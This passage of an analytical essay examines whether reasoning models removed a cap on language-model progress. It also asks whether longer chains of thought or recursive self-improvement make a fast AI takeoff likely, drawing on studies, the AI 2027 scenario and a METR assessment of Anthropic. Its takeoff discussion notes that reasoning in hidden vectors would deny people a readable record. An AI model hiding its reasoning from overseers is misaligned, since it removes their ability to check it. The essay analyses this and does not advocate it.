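Cascade errors were the most common type, ahead of memory errors. Agents could usually find the earlier information, but that didn't help if the information was wrong.

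Taking more steps didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 but scored slightly lower. Agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which Xu and colleagues interpret as relying more on earlier results and checking less.

They also tried clearing the code environment once, partway through a task, which forced the agent to rebuild its results from the conversation. This helped slightly on tasks that had been going badly and hurt substantially on tasks that had been going well. Like restarting a chain of thought before a trap, resetting helps only if there is a way to detect that the chain has gone wrong.

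In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied four other kinds of work: using websites, operating a computer by text commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks by adding subtasks and collected more than 3,100 runs, mostly from models released in 2025. Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later with databases and text commands. A constant error rate per subtask fits this pattern badly, because it would produce the largest losses at the start. But each extra subtask may add more than one action, which would also change the shape of the curve.

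An AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72.5% were failures in carrying out the task. Cascade errors, in which later steps build on an early mistake, are only part of this share, which also includes bad plans, misread instructions and trouble with the environment. The other 27.5% were failures of memory or false assumptions. Wang and colleagues also observe that planning mistakes often come early and affect everything that follows. In one of their examples, a database query fails to exclude deleted records, so every later analysis uses the wrong table and all the totals come out too high, without any error message.

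Stronger models released since both studies would probably score higher, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model. An agent can check that a query is valid by running it, but gets no signal if the query answers the wrong question.

### Which work has cheap checks?

The cost of checking varies a great deal between kinds of work, and so does what a check can miss:

| Work | Cheap check | What it can miss |
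|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof assistant | A formal statement that doesn't say what people meant |
| Puzzles and calculations with fixed rules | A short program | Mistakes in stating the rules |
| Rebuilding an existing program | Comparing its output with the original's | Inputs that nobody tried |
| New software | Tests, if someone writes good ones | Needs that nobody thought to test |
| Data analysis | Running the code, which exposes crashes | A wrong filter or definition that gives a plausible number |
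| Choosing what to research | Usually none until the results come in | Most mistakes |

Reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to check, so models should be strongest on the work near the top.

Most real projects mix several of these kinds of work, so their reliability depends on the steps that have no check. Suppose perfect checkers cover all but 30 of a project's 1,000 steps. If each of those 30 has a 2% chance of an error that nobody notices, the project succeeds about 55% of the time. Voting on the 30 would help if the copies made different mistakes, but these steps are often judgements about what to count or what to try next, and copies of the same model may well share the same bias.

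## Did reasoning tokens lift a cap on language-model progress?

In 2022, some writers on AI argued that transformers had a handicap that developers would soon remove. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, did the same fixed series of steps for every token, however hard the question, yet it could write working code. They reasoned that if a network could do that much with so few steps, a model that had learned to reason step by step would do far more, and general AI might need no further breakthrough. One of them gave a median estimate of about 2030 for the arrival of general AI.

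Doubters saw the same limit and drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights about how its parts interact, many of which depend on earlier ones. A network with a fixed number of layers can build only so many new ideas on top of one another. They allowed that recurrence, in which a network feeds its results back into itself, might get around this limit.

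Chain of thought is a kind of recurrence, because the model's output becomes its next input. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention it in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people used to object that language models think in a single pass, but that models now produce long chains of reasoning, which they then review and extend. Yudkowsky and Soares use this as an example of researchers getting past an obstacle, and don't claim that it is enough for superintelligence.

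### The argument in steps

The cap argument runs as follows:

1. A transformer can do only a fixed number of dependent steps in one forward pass.
2. Some of the work people want from AI, such as research, needs more dependent steps than that.
3. A model that can't build on its own written steps therefore can't do this work, however much data and computing power its developers use.
4. Reasoning models can build on their own written steps.
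5. So a structural limit on the progress of language models has gone.

The first premise is the safest, although the 2022 version stated it loosely. In that version, a single call to a transformer runs in constant time, which is true of the number of layers but not of the total work. Its example of something GPT-3 could never do in one call was dividing large whole numbers, which is a bad example because division is in TC0. Tracking the five cups is a better one, if TC0 ≠ NC1.

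Liu and colleagues defend a claim close to the second premise, which they call the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They propose that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total work, but more processors speed up only the easy ones, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

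They also prove that if the network inside a diffusion model is in TC0, the whole model, which refines its output over many rounds, stays in TC0 no matter how many rounds it runs. Repetition alone therefore doesn't guarantee extra serial depth.

But there is little evidence that ordinary valuable work is serial in this sense. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, but their claim covers the hardest cases, not typical ones. Models also keep doing in one pass what people had assumed would take many steps, as GPT-6 Astra's results without a chain of thought showed. I think the second premise is true of some research, but nobody knows how much.

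### The limit per token and the limit on written text

The third premise doesn't fully support the conclusion that a limit has gone, because the limit on a single pass remains. Astra, like GPT-3, has a finite number of layers, and training on long chains of thought doesn't add more. Looping layers increases the number of steps per token but doesn't make it unlimited.

On the other hand, there was never a limit in principle on what a model could compute by writing. GPT-3 also read its own output. It had 96 layers and room for 2,048 tokens, so by the count in the first section it could have taken up to about 200,000 steps in sequence. Apart from the length of the context window, the theorems about chains of thought apply equally to the transformers of 2020 and 2026. So the architecture did not gain a new ability in 2024.

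The history of o1 and R1 suggests that what changed in 2024 was the training, and a comparison of two DeepSeek models gives a rough estimate of the effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3's base model and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, so the extra training added about as much as a year of their progress.

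The gap may understate the effect because, as Epoch AI points out in its analysis of reasoning models, V3 was trained partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

Liu and colleagues suggest why training could make such a difference without any change in architecture. They interpret recent reinforcement-learning experiments as evidence that ordinary pretraining already gives a model both fast methods that resemble memorisation and slower ones that generalise better. A model with too little computation available uses the fast ones. On this reading, reinforcement learning partly teaches a model to use what it has already learned.

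The cap was real in the sense that developers in 2022 couldn't get a language model to work through long problems reliably, even by making it somewhat larger. But this was a learning problem, and a better training method could solve it.

### Too wide for deep thinking?

The blogger Taylor Lunt thinks the more important limit remains. He distinguishes shallow thinking, which applies existing insights, from deep thinking, which finds new ones by searching a huge space of possibilities. Chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Excluding obviously terrible moves reduces this to about 10⁴⁰, and what players have learned over centuries reduces it further. A modern player can learn most of that knowledge without having to discover it.

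Machines can find such insights for themselves. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman in three days by playing millions of games against itself. Lunt estimates that playing a single game with the trained program takes 10 to 100 billion times less computing than the training did. He argues that a language model in use resembles AlphaGo Zero playing a game rather than training. It applies human insights from its training text, and a chain of thought lets it apply more of them in a row.

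If that is right, an AI that could find new insights on demand would need something like a training run for each hard problem. Lunt guesses that this would take at least a million times more computing power than GPT-4.5 had. If the computing power available to AI grows 2.25-fold each year, a millionfold increase takes about 17 years.

The theorems don't answer this objection, because they concern serial steps and Lunt is talking about total work. A chain of thought doesn't help with a search that would take 10³⁰ tokens. Liu and colleagues make the same exception, saying that for problems outside P, the exponential amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial.

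Lunt's earlier post, *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, attributed this weakness to the models being too wide. A reader replied that chain of thought lets models make progress that they can't make in one pass, and that it is probably sufficient given enough training. If it isn't, the reader added, companies will notice and build large recurrent models within the decade. Lunt conceded that almost any architecture would work at a large enough scale, including a language model that stores gigabytes of notes, but he thought that scale was out of reach for current designs.

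I don't find the millionfold figure convincing. It rests on treating all discovery like learning Go from nothing, but nobody who makes a discovery starts from nothing. Lunt himself says that brilliant researchers do better than others partly because they have absorbed more of their field's existing knowledge, and language models have absorbed a great deal of it. An AI agent with a computer can also write a program that does the search, using far less compute per step than writing each step in words.

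He proposes testing a model on a randomly generated two-player game, in which each player picks one of two moves and a small set of rules determines the next position. The model would have to say whether the first player can force a win within a given number of moves. Knowing chess or Go would not help.

Lunt thought a language model would so obviously fail that the experiment wasn't worth running. But failure wouldn't prove much, because exact answers to such questions probably take exponential time in the worst case. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go very well but hasn't solved it, couldn't guarantee them either.

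Results from 2026 count against the claim that models are helpless outside familiar patterns, where Lunt compared their intelligence to a shrimp's. Even without a chain of thought, Astra solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

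Lunt replies that outsiders can't tell whether a model found an insight or had read one like it, perhaps, as he puts it, on the Turkish internet 20 years ago. That is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it also makes his claim hard to refute. These results show that models can do much more without thinking deeply than he expected.

### One more step at a time?

Another sceptical argument from early 2025 was that models had begun to reason in steps but were unlikely to get far. On this view, people have one ability for producing ideas and another for judging them, and language models have only the first. Reasoning models compensate by reading their own ideas and reacting to them. The best models at the time could manage about four dependent steps in a row, and they would gain one more reliable step every so many months instead of improving by steady doubling. That would put human-level AI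 more than ten years away.

Readers objected that R1's long, repetitive chains were poor evidence that each extra step was getting harder, because R1 kept rechecking its work when nothing in its training rewarded it for being brief. They also noted that people without pen and paper can't do many steps without a mistake either. One reader preferred to extrapolate time horizons, the length of tasks models can do. If models could do half-hour mathematics tasks and that length doubled every six months, they would reach 64-hour tasks in three and a half years.

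So far, the doubling forecast has done better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of one hour on software tasks. METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in 13 months, faster than the reader had assumed.

The sceptic's view fits some tasks, however, such as the swapping puzzle that Guo and colleagues used. In software work, models can rely on error messages and test results for much of the judging that the sceptic thought they couldn't do.

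The same argument included a harder case, inventing new concepts. A mathematician who uses the concept of a group skips hundreds of steps that earlier mathematicians condensed into it, and a language model gets the concept ready-made from its training text. People also absorb a new idea until they can use it without effort, but a model's written insight stays in its context window because its weights don't change while it works.

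Developers could also update the weights. A common fine-tuning method changes only 1.5% to 7% of a model's parameters and costs very little compared with training from scratch. It is an open question whether this would let a model build new concepts on earlier ones as people do, and lengthening chains of thought doesn't settle it.

### Training or longer thinking?

If the old obstacle was one of learning, it matters how much of the gain came from better training and how much from the extra steps. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares early reasoning models with the models they came from. On MATH level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 percentage points when the model wrote the same number of tokens. It also taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long, which added another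 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, reinforcement learning added 9 points at equal token counts, and most of the gain again came from longer chains.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is more even. Its researchers estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in pretraining to get the same improvement. They fitted a curve to the scores of a family of models trained with different amounts of computing power, then read off the amount that would match the reasoning model's score. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times the computing power of GPT-4o. Across benchmarks and models, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computing power actually used.

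To separate the sources of this gain, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with 3.7's long thinking switched off and once with it on. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the factors multiply, a tenfold total gain means roughly threefold from each.

The two results are closer than they look:

- Ord counts percentage points on a benchmark and Epoch counts multiples of computing power, and the two scales don't have to divide a gain in the same proportions.
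- Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with long thinking off, so Epoch's figure for training includes some longer thinking.
- Claude 3.7 may have improved for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning, which Epoch's researchers acknowledge.

Neither split cleanly separates the two causes. The longer chains were useful because training had taught the model to use them, so much of Ord's 28 points is due to both.

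It is also unclear how much of the gain from longer chains comes from serial depth. A model can use 30 times as many tokens to take more dependent steps, or to try 30 approaches and keep the best. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses OpenAI's chart for o1, in which accuracy rises in a straight line as thinking grows by factors of ten. Repeated guessing gives much the same shape. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, it succeeds 20% of the time after 22 attempts and 80% after 160. Across problems of varying difficulty, the rise is longer and straighter. Forethought guesses that o1 does better than this, but the chart doesn't show by how much.

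Controlled tests give better evidence for depth. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, one long chain solved graph problems that a vote over many short chains didn't. However, those problems were designed to be serial, unlike benchmark questions.

Redwood Research makes a further distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Longer jobs naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. If a model spends $5 on a job that a person would do for $500, and its successor spends $50 on a $5,000 job, the successor uses ten times the computing power. Its cost is still 1% of the human price, though. Redwood counts a gain as inference scaling only when the cost rises as a share of the human price, and suspects that most gains in 2025 weren't of that kind.

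In October 2025 Ord argued that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were running out. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% took either 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the second option because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining, each tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by at least 5.5. He thought leading developers were close to that point.

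The slowdown hadn't appeared by June 2026. The best score on Epoch's index had risen from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5, about 12 points in eight months.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If reasoning models removed a real obstacle, the trend should bend when they arrive. It does bend in 2024, but the date and size of the change depend on the measure:

| Measure | Slower pace | Faster pace | When it changed |
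|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, one line with a break | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| Epoch's index, by type of model | 6 points a year (non-reasoning) | 14 points a year (reasoning) | September 2024, by definition |
| METR's time horizon, as Epoch fits it | – | 40% faster | October 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, as METR fits it | Doubles in about 196 days (whole series since 2019) | Doubles in 89 days (since 2024) | Start of 2024, chosen by METR |

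The first row doesn't fit the cap argument well, because it puts the acceleration five months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Unreleased models could have helped to train others before then, though. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models.

The April date may partly depend on a single data point. In the table behind that estimate, Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points with a date of May 2024. Its later table separates two versions of the model, with the May version at 127.2 and the September one at 132.7. Dating a September score to May would make the break appear earlier. But others who have fitted a break to METR's data put it in February or March 2024, and several models that don't reason at length lie on the faster line. The data probably can't date the break to within half a year.

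Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They ran the test on the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and a coding benchmark called WeirdML.

On the first three, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly rising curves did nearly as well, so the data also fit progress that was already speeding up gradually.

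WeirdML, which gives models no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch attributes this to developers not aiming their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch also warns that developers lengthened chains, expanded reinforcement learning and used more computing power on answers all within a few months, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

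METR's figures look the most dramatic. Doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold a year, while doubling every 196 days means less than fourfold. The estimate depends heavily on the starting point, though, and the same data give 131 days if the fit begins in 2023. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the faster pace. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Other organisations later estimated doubling times of around four months, which is still faster than the long-run trend.

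If the cap was binding, models without long chains of thought should also have been levelling off. In Epoch's later table, the best non-reasoning score stalled for a year, going from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5, nearly as fast as reasoning models have improved since. The average of 6 points a year is lower because it includes the flat year after GPT-4.

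These models could still write short chains of thought in their answers, so the index doesn't isolate what a model can do in a single pass. Astra also improved on the tests that forbid any chain of thought, which do isolate this. Its gains suggest that if fixed depth limits what models can do in one pass, the best models were still approaching that limit two years after o1.

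## Does longer serial reasoning make a fast takeoff more likely?

After OpenAI released o1, people who agreed that reasoning models were a real advance drew opposite conclusions about takeoff. Some argued that long chains of thought make it more gradual, because the strongest results are expensive at first. Others replied that models can now think for longer than before, and much faster than a person, which is what a fast takeoff requires.

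### A costly preview of the next model

The case for a gradual takeoff starts from a rule of thumb about scores:

score = a log T + b log I

Here T is the computing power used to train the model and I is the computing power it uses on each answer. If a and b are equal, giving today's model 100 times as much thinking improves its score as much as training a successor with 100 times the computing power. A company could then see what the successor could do before training it, by paying $500 for an answer instead of $5. New abilities would first appear as expensive demonstrations and become cheap later, so people would have some warning.

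The two factors needn't be equal. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that 100 times as much thinking had the same effect as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which would make b twice as large as a. A preview would then take even less compute, because ten times as much thinking would show what 100 times as much reinforcement learning would achieve.

But the rule can't hold over the whole range, because no amount of thinking would let GPT-2 solve competition mathematics. People have similar limits. If a good scientist solves a problem in a month, a weaker one who has failed for 20 years probably won't solve it in 40. A preview also works best where answers are easy to check, so it would show a model's future ability at mathematics sooner than its future ability to choose research projects.

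Long reasoning can give a preview of what later models will do, and it can also speed up their development. When a model solves a hard problem after a long search, its developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the short version. The next model then solves such problems with much less computation, and it can solve harder ones with a long search of its own. AlphaGo Zero improved in roughly this way.

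The logarithm also gives some reason to worry about a fast takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, an algorithm that needs a hundredth of the computing power would equal about three years of growth, and it could arrive all at once. Companies could use their expensive reasoning to look for such an algorithm.

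Gradual also doesn't mean slow. An eight-month takeoff would count as fast even if every stage appeared first as a costly demonstration.

The price of long reasoning may be a better argument for a slower start to takeoff. In one common scenario, a company trains a human-level model and then uses the same chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. When OpenAI first showed its o3 model, a single abstract puzzle cost about $3,000 at the highest setting, and nobody could run that many copies at that price. But the price of a given level of performance was falling roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in three years.

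### Three hundred times human speed

A well-known estimate from 2024 compares how fast models and people think. A model that writes 100 tokens a second all day produces 8.64 million tokens, while a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours produces 28,800. The model produces 300 times as many because it is 100 times faster and runs three times as long. It can produce 864,000 tokens, equal to 30 days of human thinking, in 2.4 hours.

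It also uses little energy. In the same estimate, a machine that draws 24 kilowatts runs about 100 chains at once and does the thinking of 30,000 people, which is less than one watt per person. A human brain uses 10 to 30 watts.

Running a single chain of thought faster speeds up serial work, which can't be divided even among a million copies.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a person thinks at one token a second, because people do a lot of thinking without words. If a second of human thought equals ten of a model's tokens, the model's speed advantage shrinks to 30 times. If the model also needs ten times as many steps, because it rechecks its work and explores dead ends, the advantage shrinks to 3 times. A model that needs 300 times as many tokens as a person takes just as long. Long chains use up the speed advantage, and so do previews. Unless the extra thinking can run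 in parallel, 100 times as much thinking turns 2.4 hours into ten days.

### What faster thinking doesn't speed up

Research isn't all thinking. If thinking takes up a share p of research time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the overall pace rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of research time spent thinking | Pace if thinking is 10 times faster | Pace if it is 300 times faster | Pace if it is instant |
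|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 75 | 100 |

In the first two rows, it hardly matters whether models think 10 or 300 times faster than people, so doubts about the 300 figure matter little. The share of the work that isn't thinking has a much larger effect.

Experiments make up much of that share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Training a new generation of models can take months, even if the ideas behind it came quickly.

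METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows why experiments are hard to avoid. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. A faster thinker would have the ideas sooner but would still have to test them. METR also had six AI models try to improve an already optimised version, with up to $10,000 of computing power, and they made only small contributions.

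Epoch AI published a similar argument in 2025, soon after the first reasoning models came out. It expected them to become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", whose answers are easy to check, and guessed there was a 60% chance of an AI better than top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. But it didn't expect them to automate AI research end to end within a few years, because so much of that work needs feedback from experiments.

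Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's opposing view that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the mathematics that models are good at, because both reward great persistence in finding easy gains. Models went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to a claimed solution of one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. If Patel is right, they could improve at AI research just as quickly.

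The formula also treats the rest of the work as fixed, but it may shrink. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every six months. After one halving, the same chips could run twice as many experiments of the same size, so better algorithms would ease the bottleneck that limits algorithmic progress. Researchers whose thinking takes almost no time could also plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer.

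On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many recent algorithms help mainly at large scale. If so, experiments have to grow with the models, and a better algorithm may be of little use until there are enough chips for it. One study tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, but its results were inconclusive.

They also describe a bottleneck in improving the algorithms themselves. If training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI makes one of them use 100 times less, total compute falls by slightly less than half. Progress comes in a spurt while AI works on the part it is good at, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other part too. They expect these spurts in work that takes little compute to check, such as making a model run faster, and slower gains in work that takes a lot, such as designing new architectures.

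### Would recurrence change this?

In some forecasts, AI escapes the limits of written reasoning altogether. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company's AI systems develop a form of latent reasoning in March 2027, called "neuralese", that passes on vectors as well as tokens.

Even in this story, other things besides thinking limit progress. The company soon runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. The formula above gives the same fourfold speedup if programming had been about three quarters of the work.

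Recurrence may not speed up a takeoff much. Models can already take as many serial steps as they have room to write. Recurrence would let each step carry more information and perhaps reduce the number of steps, but that would speed up only the part of the work that is thinking. It would also remove some of the warning. When an early preview of a capability takes a lot of compute but is written as text, people can read how the model got there, which they couldn't do if the reasoning were in vectors.

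### Takeoff from a different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a very fast takeoff for reasons unrelated to chain of thought. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is that the human brain's design has to fit into a small genome, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets. He guesses that once researchers find the algorithm for this core, training a human-level system will take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing power that companies used for language models in 2022.

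This kind of AI would then go from first looking impressive to far surpassing people in at most two years, and possibly in a single training run. Byrnes guesses that this would take up to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement is the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low, so he predicts a sharp takeoff even if AI does no research. Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think the difficulty is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will make the effort rise even faster.

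The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such an algorithm, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but says that a short idea can take a long time to find, as with some mathematical proofs. A second objection, in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers would use AI's advantages, such as speed and scale, to make up for its weaknesses well before it reached human level, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require some obstacle that takes years to remove, and he can't see what it would be.

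Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers a more relaxed group of skeptics, such as Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also think that language models won't reach general AI. Alexander doesn't discuss Byrnes, but his argument bears on both. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, the rule that something that has lasted a years has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally big advance within nine years. It gives a 25% chance within three years, since the chance of lasting at least that much longer is 9/12, or 75%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

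He also expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and then progress at the same rate. He thinks companies will keep scaling what they have until it stops working, then try existing alternatives. This is his main disagreement with Byrnes, who expects the new kind of AI to jump far past the old one.

One of Alexander's points could support the sharper version. He says a new paradigm would spread quickly because companies already have the computing power to scale it up. If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm needs only a thousandth of the usual computing power, those companies could run it at very large scale from the start.

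History gives some support to a smoother takeoff. Alexander lists chain of thought alongside the transformer as a landmark discovery, and it sped up Epoch's index from 6 or 8 points a year to about 15, which is a big change but far from an explosion.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

For a takeoff driven by language models, the question is whether better models speed up AI research enough to keep the process going by itself. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, call this self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stop growing. They measure the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

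1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they take this to be 1.
2. How much capabilities improve when algorithms do. A tenfold gain in efficiency is worth about 15 points on Epoch's index.
3. How much research effort grows when capabilities do, which nobody has measured well.

For the loop to sustain itself, 15 more points must increase effective research tenfold, or about 15% per point. The researchers roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that another of the company's models, Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold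 figure is very likely too high.

At 9%, the loop amplifies progress, but each round adds less than the one before. An initial gain of 15 points leads to 8.5 more, then 4.8, then 2.7, for an eventual total of about 34. At 15%, every round would add another 15 points.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times for Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, researchers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points for the loop to sustain itself. If the true gain was only 1.3- to 1.6-fold, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold,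 which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

Naam also argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each further gain yields less, and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with him about diminishing returns but find that AI progress has sped up, with each unit of it costing more than the last.

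Cunningham and colleagues are less confident that the loop will stay weak. The return per point has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2026 METR note, two of them write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

The loop can also be stronger than it appears from any one company's data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that when organisations share improvements, progress across the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's does. In the model, this phase can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast without it.

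### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the work changed from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing entire files. Anthropic also reported that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues note that in April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

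According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic reported that its systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure is less reliable than it looks. It also measures the share of work done by AI, which can rise without research going any faster.

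Estimates of the actual speed-up rose through the autumn. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, put it at 1.5-fold or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7-fold. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and unreleased models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

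METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI's help.

The finding has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.
- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.
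- When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report by a small AI news site.

Still, the report weakens Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, because he looked at public models and much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue there was a single step up and otherwise no change in pace.

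The details also fit the bottleneck formula. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and AI made the whole company about 1.8 times as fast, the work that AI speeds up would have been roughly half of the total. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, so this is only an illustration. People at Anthropic also told METR that they use AI mostly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, noted in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

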